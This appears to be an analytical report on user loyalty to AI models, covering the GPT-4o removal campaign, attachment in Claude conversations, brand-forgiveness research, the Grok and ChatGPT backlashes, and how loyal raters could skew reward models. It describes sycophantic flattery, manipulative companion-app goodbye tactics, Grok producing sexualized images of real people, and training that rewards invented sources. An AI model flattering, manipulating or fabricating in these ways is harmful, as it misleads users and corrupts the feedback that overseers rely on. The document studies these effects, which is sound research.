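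If raters dislike B and take a point off its score, the formula gives the same win rates as when they like A and give it a one-point bonus. Preference pairs therefore can't show whether users are attached to A or repelled by B. Political scientists dispute the same question about voters and parties. The difference would matter to A's maker, because users who are merely repelled by B might leave as soon as a third company offered something decent. If users come to associate AI companies with political parties, some may be repelled for reasons unrelated to the models.

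Loyal raters are usually a minority, so their effect can be hard to spot in an average. If 30% of raters give A a bonus of 1 and the rest give it none, A beats an equally good rival 57% of the time. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that A was slightly better.

Hiding the models' names removes the bonus, unless raters recognize their favorite by its style. It doesn't help detect a decline that all the models share, because a shared decline cancels out of the formula whether or not raters see the names.

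### Which model to use, and whether to use one at all

People who have to pick one of the available options are right to compare them. A voter in a two-candidate race will get one of the two whatever she thinks of them, so she can reasonably vote for a candidate she disapproves of. Likewise, a programmer who needs an assistant today should want to know which one makes fewer mistakes, and knowing that both were better last year doesn't help him choose.

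Comparing an assistant with its rival is the wrong test when choosing neither is an option. A hospital deciding whether to let an assistant advise patients needs to know how often it gives dangerous advice, and whether that is rare enough. The hospital couldn't learn either from a 73% win rate against the assistant's main rival. The same goes for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company can delay the release and fix the fault.

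Some approval signals are implicit comparisons. A user who comes back every day shows that she prefers the assistant to whatever else she could use, or to doing without. She may keep coming back as it gets worse if the alternatives also get worse or she already disliked them. Even when a survey asks only whether she approves of the assistant, she may answer by comparing it with the rival she likes least.

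If users answer as Aarslew's strong partisans did, surveys would avoid this problem by asking separately about the assistant's conduct and about whether users want to keep the assistant.

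## Do people become loyal to an AI model or persona?

Some people become loyal to an AI model. The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose users wrote tens of thousands of posts against its removal from ChatGPT and were still campaigning eight months after it was removed. Most users seem far less committed. Many use several assistants at once, and few conversations show strong attachment.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

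OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users liked its warm, agreeable manner, although OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 because it flattered people too much.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

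The dispute soon resumed. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" on X and added, "I hope it dies soon".

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that feedback about its warmth had shaped the newer models. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, and the number of #keep4o posts peaked around that date. Business and education customers could still use it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page.

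The campaign then changed its aims. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes one supporter's October post asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI was about to shut off the oldest version still available to developers, which dated from the model's first release.

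### What the protesters said they wanted

Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them and marked the grievances. About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, in which the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13% showed practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's way of working. These figures include the 6% of posts that showed both.

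Some of the attached users had named a character but believed it existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. In that user's view, OpenAI could not preserve Rui by keeping the same website, chat history and brand. This may be why Lai found few stories of people moving their companion to another service.

Many protesters also objected to losing the choice. Among posts that mentioned this loss, 28% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned it were not clearly more likely to use language about friendship and grief. People can be angry about a forced change without loving what they lost, so some of the protest may be weak evidence of loyalty.

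Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows how often each main reason appeared. A post could count toward two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
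| The style or quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The relationship was the most common reason, but more than 60% of the posts that gave a reason didn't mention it. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 21% wanted OpenAI to stop altering the model's behavior, for instance by switching conversations to other models. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, as we would expect if the posters didn't consider the alternatives a substitute.

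These percentages are shares of posts, so a few devoted people could account for much of the total. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. Anyone using the hashtag had probably already taken a side, so neither sample can show how typical GPT-4o users felt. Wu also used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. In a check of 200 posts, its labels for the reasons matched one human researcher's reasonably well, but Wu hasn't yet checked its labels for the demands in the same way.

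The share of attached users may also depend on language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first two days of the protest and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, and Naito was the only human who classified the posts, with help from an AI model. But the gap is large enough that estimates based only on English posts could be badly wrong for users who speak other languages.

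### What users lost

Users often complained that the newer models were cold and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. If those models were in fact just as empathetic, loyalty might have distorted the users' judgment.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared the empathy of GPT-4o with that of two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The study used 14 scripted conversations, including one about panic attacks and one with a lonely retiree, and ran each script five times on each model. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies for empathy on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini.

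The models differed more on safety. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The researchers considered this result the most critical for safety.

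The study is weak evidence that users imagined the change. Most people who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT got GPT-5 or, later, GPT-5.2, and the researchers tested neither. They also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have removed the difference users had noticed. The AI judge came from a company that one of the researchers founded, and nobody had yet compared its scores with human experts' scores. All three averages were close to nine out of ten, so the scale may have had little room to show a difference.

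A model can also recognize and acknowledge feelings without sounding warm. Fortune reported that users objected partly to the new model's colder personality. OpenAI said it had improved the personality of later models in response to such feedback, which suggests it thought the complaint had some basis.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed more understanding because it was less consistent. People may have remembered its occasional brilliant replies and forgotten the mediocre ones. The evidence is weak, because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores of o4-mini varied most, but it never attracted a comparable following. The researchers explain this by saying that few people used o4-mini for ordinary conversation.

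Other losses were practical. A creative professional in Lai's sample called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called it "a vital accessibility aid" and another who said it supported people with disabilities and chronic illness. Developers could still use GPT-4o after February 2026, but not the version ChatGPT users had most recently known. OpenAI removed that version four days after the retirement and, as of August, had not released a permanent copy of it. Users who had written careful instructions to suit that version's behavior had good reason to complain, whether or not they felt affection for it.

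The protest therefore shows that some people were attached to GPT-4o, but not that they couldn't see its faults. None of Wu's categories covers whether people admitted that the model had faults. A user may know that an assistant flatters her and still want to keep it. She may also not know that it would miss signs of a crisis, since most users never see such a conversation and a person in crisis is badly placed to judge the reply. Because the protesters were reacting to a removal, we can't tell from their posts whether they would have lowered their ratings if GPT-4o had deceived them.

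### Attachment in ordinary conversations

Protests attract the most committed people. Sharma and colleagues offer a view of more ordinary use, because they looked for attachment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They graded it on four levels:

- **None:** the user treats Claude as a tool for a task.
- **Mild:** the user enjoys talking to it but has an independent sense of self-worth.
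- **Moderate:** Claude starts to replace human relationships, as when a user writes "you understand me better than anyone".
- **Severe:** the user's identity has become entangled with it, as in "I don't know who I am without you".

The researchers analyzed 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, about one in 360. Their first filter may have missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, so the true figure could be slightly higher. The figure also counts conversations rather than people, so if attached users talk to Claude more often than others, they make up an even smaller share of its users.

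Users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some in the romantic group kept "memory files" with names, anniversaries and a shared history so that their partner would seem the same from one conversation to the next. In more than half of the romantic cases, the user said explicitly that the relationship was real and not a role-play.

The great majority of attached users, as mentioned earlier, were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented, though such files might suggest otherwise. This matters when a company updates a model, because a user can paste a character's description into the new model but can't transfer the old model's manner that way.

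Severe attachment resembles identity attachment, but a user can have one without the other. Someone who can't get through a day without Claude may agree with every criticism of it. The two are rarely distinguishable in the transcripts, which don't show how a user responds to a damaging news report or a better rival.

Attachment seems to go with greater risk. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, signs that this had happened were more common when the user was more attached. The relationship was among the strongest for any user characteristic they examined. Attachment may make people easier to mislead, or people in difficulty may be more likely to become attached.

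### How many users are loyal?

OpenAI's 0.1% figure is the most direct measure of loyalty to GPT-4o, but it probably understates how many people wanted the model. It appears to be a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay for a subscription. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also doesn't measure loyalty to the newer models, because their users didn't have to turn down a replacement to keep using them.

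Loyalty to a single assistant seems uncommon among enthusiasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from online technology communities and professional networks in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% had used at least three. People who join technology forums probably try more assistants than most people do. Using several also doesn't rule out loyalty, because someone might write code with one and confide only in another.

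The survey also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan and 22% would move to a cheaper one, so roughly two-thirds would stay with ChatGPT. Another 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14% would stop using AI tools. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical price, but they don't suggest that these customers would stay at any price.

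One result looks like lasting favoritism, but loyalty isn't needed to explain it. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 4.16 out of five on average, compared with 2.82 among people who had started with another assistant, a group of only 39. Awan and colleagues think people judge later assistants against their first. Alternatively, people may have started with another assistant because ChatGPT didn't suit them.

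Emotional connection to the big AI brands has also been weakening. The polling firm Morning Consult measures it on a scale from 1 to 7. ChatGPT scored highest, but its score fell from 4.06 to 3.65 in four months, according to Pink, in *ChatGPT Leads the Consumer AI Category on Every Core Mental Availability Metric*. In the same article's figures, Gemini's score fell by 0.45 and Microsoft Copilot's by 0.48, both more than ChatGPT's 0.41, although Pink writes that ChatGPT's fell faster than its rivals' did. People seem to have cooled toward AI assistants in general.

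Over the same period, the share of people who said being happy with their current AI was a reason not to switch rose by about four points, to 29%. Pink calls this inertia, but it could equally be satisfaction. The share rose while emotional connection was falling, so people don't need a strong emotional connection to an assistant to stay with it.

Party politics may also lead some people to favor a company. In a 2026 poll on corporate reputations, Axios found that OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024. The gap for Anthropic, which makes Claude, was only one point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on military and surveillance uses. The poll measured public reputation rather than users' loyalty, but people who come to see an assistant as belonging to their political side may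 extend their existing political loyalty to it.

If loyal users are as rare as these figures suggest, they can't keep an assistant's average rating high by themselves. For example, if 1% of users rate it 4.5 out of five whatever it does, and the other 99% lower their rating from 4.3 to 2.3 after it deceives them, the average still falls from 4.3 to about 2.3. Loyal users matter much more where they make up most of the audience. By early 2026, the people who still chose GPT-4o had gone out of their way to do so, and their ratings would have been a poor guide to how other users would judge it.

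### How loyalty to AI differs from partisanship

Partisans are far more common than people loyal to an AI model. Most American voters identified with a party even in 2012, when the share was at its lowest. Party loyalty often lasts for decades, whereas GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years. The circumstances that help keep partisans loyal are mostly weaker for AI users, although the GPT-4o campaign reproduced some of them.

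Unlike a voter, an AI user gets the assistant she picks, whatever other people pick, and can use two on the same day. Believing that the alternatives are worse should therefore do less to keep her loyal than it does to keep a voter loyal to a party. GPT-4o's removal was different because OpenAI made one decision for everybody, and the model's supporters could change it only by campaigning together.

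Switching is also easy for most users. They can open a rival's website in seconds, whereas a disappointed partisan may have to vote for a party she has always opposed. When leaving is easy, critics are more likely to go than to stay and give low ratings, so a composition effect may be a greater danger with AI than in politics. But switching is hard for someone like Rui's companion, because no rival offers Rui.

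Most people use AI in private, and few ever have to defend their choice of assistant to others, so they have little reason to answer a survey as a show of support. The campaign gave GPT-4o's users a public group to belong to and critics to argue with. In about 13% of the posts that made a demand, people objected to the way others portrayed these users, for example as addicted or delusional. If identity attachment develops anywhere, it is probably in groups like this one. Kim's experiment suggests that insults could make such users resist evidence against the model, but none of the studies of the campaign tested this.

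Users also see an assistant's conduct for themselves, whereas voters learn about most of a politician's conduct from news they can avoid or distrust. This makes a bad reply hard to deny, unless the user can't tell that it is bad. Users who only read about harm to somebody else can avoid or distrust the report, as voters can.

Loyal users may also blame the company instead of the model, as many of GPT-4o's defenders did. One of them asked people not to hate GPT-5 either: "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Because a company can change its model at any time, a loyal user can blame almost any fault on the company's changes. Sometimes she will be right, as when OpenAI moved emotional conversations to a different model. Her approval of the company may then fall sharply while her approval of the model stays high, and a survey question about only "ChatGPT" would mix the two.

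## Do attached users forgive misbehavior or punish it harder?

Attached users probably forgive some misbehavior and punish other misbehavior harder, depending on what the assistant did. Research on brands suggests that loyal customers tend to excuse a single moderate failure, especially if they can blame it on something outside the company's control. They are less forgiving when failures are extreme or repeated, or when the company betrays whatever drew them to it. It is uncertain whether AI users react the same way, because no study seems to have measured users' attachment to an AI and then varied how badly it misbehaved.

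### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would first measure how attached people are to an assistant they already use. It would then randomly assign them to experience good conduct, a minor lapse or a serious deception, and compare how far approval fell among attached and unattached users.

Existing studies contain only parts of this design. Loureiro, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tourists and Artificial Intelligence-LLM Interaction*, surveyed 451 people about using language models as travel advisers. They asked about attachment and about forgiving mistakes, but they didn't vary the mistakes. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked and trusted a chatbot less when its replies were invalidating, and that frequent AI users gave chatbots higher ratings overall. But frequent users aren't necessarily attached, and they may still mark down a bad reply as much as anyone else.

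Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, would be a natural place to run the experiment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identified six manipulative tactics these apps use when a user says goodbye, such as implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot or carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that these tactics would keep people in the conversation longer if researchers first made them more attached to the chatbot. If so, the tactics would improve an app's usage figures most among its most attached users.

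"Punishing harder" can mean lowering a rating by more or giving a lower final rating. Suppose an attached user lowers her rating from 9 to 6 after a deception, while an indifferent user lowers his from 6 to 5. Her rating has fallen three times as far but is still higher than his. A company that looked only at final ratings would think she had forgiven the deception, while one looking for sudden changes would learn more from her than from him.

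### Why loyal customers defend a brand

In *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity*, Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava (2000) found that bad news affects committed customers differently from uncommitted ones, partly because committed customers process it in a biased way. Uncommitted customers responded better when the company disputed the news, while committed customers responded better to the argument that the news was no reason to prefer another brand. An AI company could make the second argument by pointing out that every assistant invents facts.

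Customers who identify with a brand can also defend it. Cheng, White and Chaplin found that people with close ties to a brand kept a favorable view of it after reading negative information, and saw its failure as a threat to their self-image. White said in the University of Illinois' *Research: Brand-conscious consumers take bad news to heart* that "it's really more about the self than the brand," and that people aren't defensive at all when they can feel good about themselves in some other way.

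Lisjak, Lee and Gardner also found, across four studies, that people who identified with a brand defended it less after affirming something else they valued about themselves. Thinking about their own good qualities gave them no information about the brand, so this supports motivated reasoning over the view that loyal people simply have strong, well-founded trust in a brand that has served them well. But not everyone who identified with a brand defended it this way. When the researchers prompted people to think about themselves, those who defended the brand were the ones with low implicit self-esteem, which is how people feel about themselves without deliberate thought.

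### How bad the news has to be

In *Enough Is Enough! When Identification No Longer Prevents Negative Corporate Associations*, Einwiller, Fedorikhin and colleagues (2006) varied the severity of bad news about a company. A test of AI users would need to do the same. The researchers recruited 210 shoppers at a San Diego mall and asked them to imagine having $50,000 invested with Conscience Funds, an invented company that chose socially responsible investments. The shoppers read the company's flier, then answered questions about how strongly they identified with the company. The researchers used the answers to split them into a half that identified more strongly and a half that identified less.

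Each shopper then read one of three invented newspaper articles about the company's investment returns. The company ranked 82nd of 163 funds in the neutral article and 117th in the moderately negative one. In the extremely negative article, it ranked last and was losing investors' money. The table shows the average attitude toward the company afterwards, on an 11-point scale.

| Article | Weaker identification | Stronger identification |
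|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.78 | 8.48 |
| Moderately negative | 4.99 | 6.65 |
| Extremely negative | 2.72 | 3.19 |

Einwiller and colleagues concluded that people's identification with a company protects it from moderately bad news but not from extremely bad news. People who identified strongly with the company still liked it more than others did after reading the moderately negative article, but not clearly more after the extremely negative one.

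However, they also liked it much more after the neutral article. Compared with that baseline, the moderate article lowered their attitude by 1.83 points and the extreme one by 5.29, versus 0.79 and 3.06 among people who identified weakly. The more loyal group therefore reacted more strongly to bad news, though its opinion never fell below the other group's. With about 35 people in each cell of the table, chance could explain the difference between the groups' reactions to the moderate article, but probably not the difference for the extreme one.

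In this experiment, devoted customers would have given the company a stronger warning than the others. But their opinion of it also had more room to drop because it started higher, and they had known the company for only a few minutes. The news was about poor returns rather than misconduct, so it didn't involve the values that had attracted them. Liu, Wang and Wu (2009), in *Moderators of the negativity effect*, found a similar limit in a study of a retailer, where commitment and identification softened the effect of moderately bad publicity but not of extremely bad publicity.

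### Who gets the blame

Loyal customers seem most forgiving when they think the company couldn't have prevented the failure. *The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation* (Grégoire and Fisher, 2006) analyzed answers from 101 MBA students who each recalled a business that had treated them badly. Nearly all had complained and remained dissatisfied. The students rated their earlier relationship with the business, how much it was to blame and how much they had wanted to punish it.

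Among students who thought the business had little control over the failure, those with a strong relationship wanted revenge much less than those with a weak one, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Among students who thought the business had control over it, those with a strong relationship wanted revenge slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Loyalty may also affect how much people blame a business, since students with stronger relationships tended to think the business had less control over what happened. But they were describing events from almost a year earlier on average, and lingering anger could have changed how they remembered the relationship. Only eight of them scored above the midpoint on identification with the business, so the study can't show how people who identify with a business react.

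### Repeated failures and broken promises

Attached customers can stop forgiving a company when its failures continue. *Double jeopardy* studied people who had complained about companies online. Complainants with a strong relationship to the company were forgiving when there had been no repeated failures, an effect researchers call "love is blind". After several failures, they wanted revenge more than complainants with a weak relationship did. A conciliatory reply from the company helped if there had been few failures or none. After several, it made complainants with a strong relationship more vengeful, perhaps because they had heard apologies before.

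Loyal customers can also stay angry longer. Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux (2014) found that after an online complaint, a firm's best customers lost their desire for revenge more slowly than other customers, and their wish to avoid the firm grew faster. They were also more receptive to any attempt at amends. An early apology may therefore win them back, but a company that only counts complaints might think the trouble had passed while its best customers were still leaving.

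Both studies started with people who were angry enough to complain in public. Loyal customers who forgave a failure were not in the data, so we can't tell from these results how often loyalty turns into hostility.

Another trigger is conduct that contradicts what a brand stands for. *The influence of self-brand connection on consumer reactions to symbolic incongruency* (2024) tested this in four experiments with 563 people. People closely connected to a brand felt betrayed when it acted against its established meaning, even if it had done nothing seriously wrong. They thought less of the brand, and were less willing to buy from it and more inclined to criticize it to others. In *The perils of self-brand connections*, Gaustad, Samuelsen and colleagues (2018) found that closely connected customers also reacted badly when a takeover or repositioning changed what a brand meant.

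These results appear to contradict White's, but she expects the same limit. She suggests that a devoted Apple customer who is unmoved by other bad news could lose the connection altogether over working conditions in iPhone factories. Similarly, a user who loves an assistant for its honesty should mind a lie more than a user who loves it for its jokes. This reasoning may also help explain why a change of manner was enough to set off the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

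### Humanlike machines that make mistakes

Experiments with automated advisers come closer to AI assistants, but they test mistakes rather than betrayals. In three experiments that predate today's assistants, De Visser and colleagues (2016) gave participants advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Participants kept trusting the more humanlike advisers for longer, especially when they felt more uncertain. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers also made humanlike efforts to repair trust, so how an adviser handles its mistakes may matter more than how human it seems.

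In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) tested whether a friendly manner has the same effect. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A research assistant in a nearby room secretly typed Tobi's messages. Tobi spoke casually to about half the students, calling them "friend", and formally to the rest, calling them "master". The researchers had rigged the fourth and sixth rounds to lose money.

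Students had invested more with the friendly Tobi, and their investments stayed steadier after the losses. Mou and colleagues had expected the losses to damage trust in the friendly version more, because people might feel let down by a friend. The students had only just met Tobi, though, so a pleasant tone may explain the result without any attachment. Some may have disliked being called "master". It is also sensible to keep following an adviser after one or two losses on a risky investment.

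In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) studied how trust in an AI doctor recovers after a failure, using 512 participants. People regained more trust if the AI seemed human, offered emotional support or blamed itself rather than outside causes. Accepting blame therefore seems to help a machine regain trust after a mistake, though admitting that it lied on purpose might reduce trust further.

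### Companion users who hear offensive remarks

The best evidence on how attached users respond to real misconduct comes from interviews. For *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) collected 77 social media complaints about AI companions that had made discriminatory remarks, and interviewed 20 of the people who complained. All 20 had used companion apps for more than six months and spent at least five hours a week on them.

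Many users were badly hurt. One woman said that when her AI boyfriend said something discriminatory, it felt as if a friend had betrayed her. Another user was angry and heartbroken, but couldn't bring herself to delete the conversation because of "the beautiful memories between us".

They also had ways to excuse the companion. All 20 compared companions to babies that other users could corrupt, and one complained that some users behave "like bad parents". Seventeen also described a companion as a machine and tended to blame its training data or developers. Eleven saw it as an actor whose role explained the prejudice. One woman said she didn't mind some bias from a character she had chosen as a playboy and thought it was fitting.

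Nine of the 20 responded by giving the companion low ratings, which some of them meant as instruction rather than punishment. One wanted the developers to know about the problem, and another hoped that good users' feedback would improve the companion for everyone. A low rating of one reply can therefore come from someone who doesn't intend to leave.

Other users repaired the conversation themselves. Six erased the offensive part, and six asked for a new reply or rewrote the old one, sometimes as an apology. A company that looked only at the final version of the conversation might find a polite companion and a user who kept coming back.

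Fan and colleagues chose people who had complained publicly and tried to correct their AI companion, so their sample leaves out users who said nothing and probably most of those who quit at the first insult. The study shows that attached users can be deeply hurt and still stay, but not how common that is.

Two other studies found similar ways of separating a companion from its faults. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (2026), De Ruiter interviewed 11 people who considered a Replika or ChatGPT companion an important part of their lives. When problems arose, they tended to stop treating it as someone they could hold responsible and to see it more as an object. Forgiveness doesn't apply when a user blames a technical limitation, because the user isn't holding anyone responsible.

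*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined how people respond when a companion changes or disappears. Some users blamed outside interference, kept their affection for the companion and asked others how to get around the platform's restrictions. They saw safeguards as obstacles between them and the "real" companion, so they might lower their approval if a company fixed the companion's misbehavior. Other users thought the companion itself had changed, and mourned it instead of trying to get it back.

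### Grok's growth during the image scandal

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, flooded the social network X with sexualized images of real people, including minors, at users' request. The images caused global outrage and official investigations. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cited data from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January.

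Reuters's shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so 17.8% is probably Grok's share among those three rather than among all chatbots. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) uses a different measure from the same firm, in which Grok's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 12.0% to 15.2%. Grok's share grew by about 27% on both measures.

Neither figure shows that existing users forgave Grok. Daily downloads roughly doubled, from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, as news of the images broke. Many of those downloads must have come from new users, who had no loyalty to the app yet. Grok could have lost some existing users and still gained share.

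Grok's users may also have had nothing to forgive, since the victims were the people in the pictures and the users who requested the images got what they wanted. Everyone else learned from news coverage that the feature existed. X restricted the images on its platform, but Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot still produced them when asked.

Grok had other reasons to grow. Its share in the Reuters figures had already risen from 1.9% to 14% during 2025, or about 1.1 points a month, though it then gained 3.8 points in January. An analyst told Reuters he suspected promotion on X was the main cause of the growth. People who disliked Grok's conduct could easily use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, and some may never have joined. Over the previous six months, 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, compared with about half of ChatGPT's.

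Both sets of figures end in January, so we don't know whether the growth lasted. But they show that an assistant can gain users while it harms other people, so market share is a poor way to detect such harm.

### ChatGPT after the Pentagon agreement

ChatGPT's users appeared to react in the opposite way a few weeks later. In late February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its AI, and OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on a classified military network. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before.

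That means almost four times as many uninstalls as on Friday. The usual day-to-day change is about 9%. We can't tell from this increase what share of users left. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise means that about four in a thousand did. People can also delete the app and keep using ChatGPT in a browser, or install it again a week later.

The reviews changed even more. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday and then doubled on Sunday, to about 17 times Friday's number, while five-star reviews fell by half. Downloads fell only 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Angry people can organize a wave of bad reviews in a day, so the reviews were a better measure of the protest's strength than of ordinary users' opinions.

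The figures cover a single weekend, so they don't show whether the losses lasted. They also concern a contract the company signed, not a decline in the assistant's answers.

Leaving was also easy because users had an obvious alternative. Anthropic had just refused similar terms, and ChatGPT users were posting guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store that weekend. But some of its new users would probably have come without the boycott, because Claude had been among the ten most downloaded apps since its Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT.

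OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o two weeks earlier may also have contributed, since some of the model's admirers had just lost their main reason to stay. Politics may have mattered too, because President Trump had publicly attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company".

The people who left could have been devoted users who felt betrayed, or casual ones who had little to lose by switching. The public figures combine both kinds of user. OpenAI could compare how long and how heavily people who left and people who stayed had used ChatGPT before that weekend, though heavy use can come from habit as well as attachment.

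### What this means for an assistant that lies

Suppose a lawyer is loyal to an assistant that invents a legal precedent. The brand research suggests he will excuse the first one. If the assistant keeps inventing precedents, he will probably become less willing to excuse it, and he could become angrier than a colleague who never liked the assistant. Nobody knows how many invented precedents that would take.

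Attached users should have much less reason to be lenient if they see proof that the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway. Those who chose the assistant because it seemed honest may also resent a lie told to cover up the mistake more than the mistake itself.

He might not object if the invention helped him win and harmed only the other side. If he does object, he can switch to a rival assistant, and his departure will at least appear in the usage figures. Someone whose companion exists in only one app is more likely to stay and argue with it, so her anger may appear only as a few low ratings among months of daily visits.

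## What happens when loyal users' ratings are used as training data?

Training on loyal users' ratings can make an assistant misbehave more if loyalty changes which replies those users prefer, but it does much less damage if loyalty only makes them rate everything higher. Nobody seems to have trained one assistant on loyal users' ratings and another on everyone else's, so the evidence comes from the mathematics of reward models, experiments with simulated users, and what happened when OpenAI and Meta trained models on feedback from the public.

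### Three ways loyalty can affect a rating

A loyal user may rate everything her assistant writes higher by a fixed amount. This bonus can hide a decline when she compares the assistant with a rival, but it cancels out when she compares two replies from the same model.

With thumbs ratings, the bonus doesn't cancel out. Suppose that without it, a loyal user would give a thumbs-up to 73% of good replies and 50% of bad ones. Adding a bonus of 3 to every reply's score raises these figures to 98% and 95%. She still favors good replies, but the difference has shrunk from 23 percentage points to 3, so a company needs many more of her ratings to learn which replies are better.

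A loyal user may also excuse misbehavior. If one reply invents a source and the other is honest, this leniency raises only the first reply's rating, so it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. The reward model then learns to treat inventing a source as a smaller fault than other people think it is.

Finally, she may like the traits that made her attached, such as an assistant's habit of telling her it missed her. The reward model then gives higher scores to replies with those traits, and training produces more of them. More users may then become attached, and their ratings go into the next round of training. This can happen even if nobody excuses any misbehavior.

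### How many forgiving raters it takes

Suppose an assistant writes two replies to the same question. Reply A is one unit more pleasing than reply B, but it supports the user's opinion with an invented source. Most raters subtract 2 units for the invented source, which puts A one unit behind, so they prefer A 27% of the time. Loyal raters subtract only 0.2 units, which puts A 0.8 units ahead, so they prefer A 69% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much loyal users discount misbehavior.

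If loyal raters supply a share *p* of the comparisons, A wins more than half of them when:

$$0.69p + 0.27(1 - p) > 0.5$$

This happens when *p* is above about 55%, and the reward model then gives A the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in general, standard training ranks replies by their average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score. With only two replies, the one that wins more often ranks higher.

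The company then trains the assistant to earn high scores. In an idealized version of this training, the odds that the assistant writes A instead of B change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}$$

β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The table uses β = 5 and an assistant that wrote A half the time before training.

| Comparisons from loyal raters | How often A wins | A's score minus B's | How often the trained assistant writes A |
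|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 | Under 1% |
| 30% | 40% | −0.43 | 11% |
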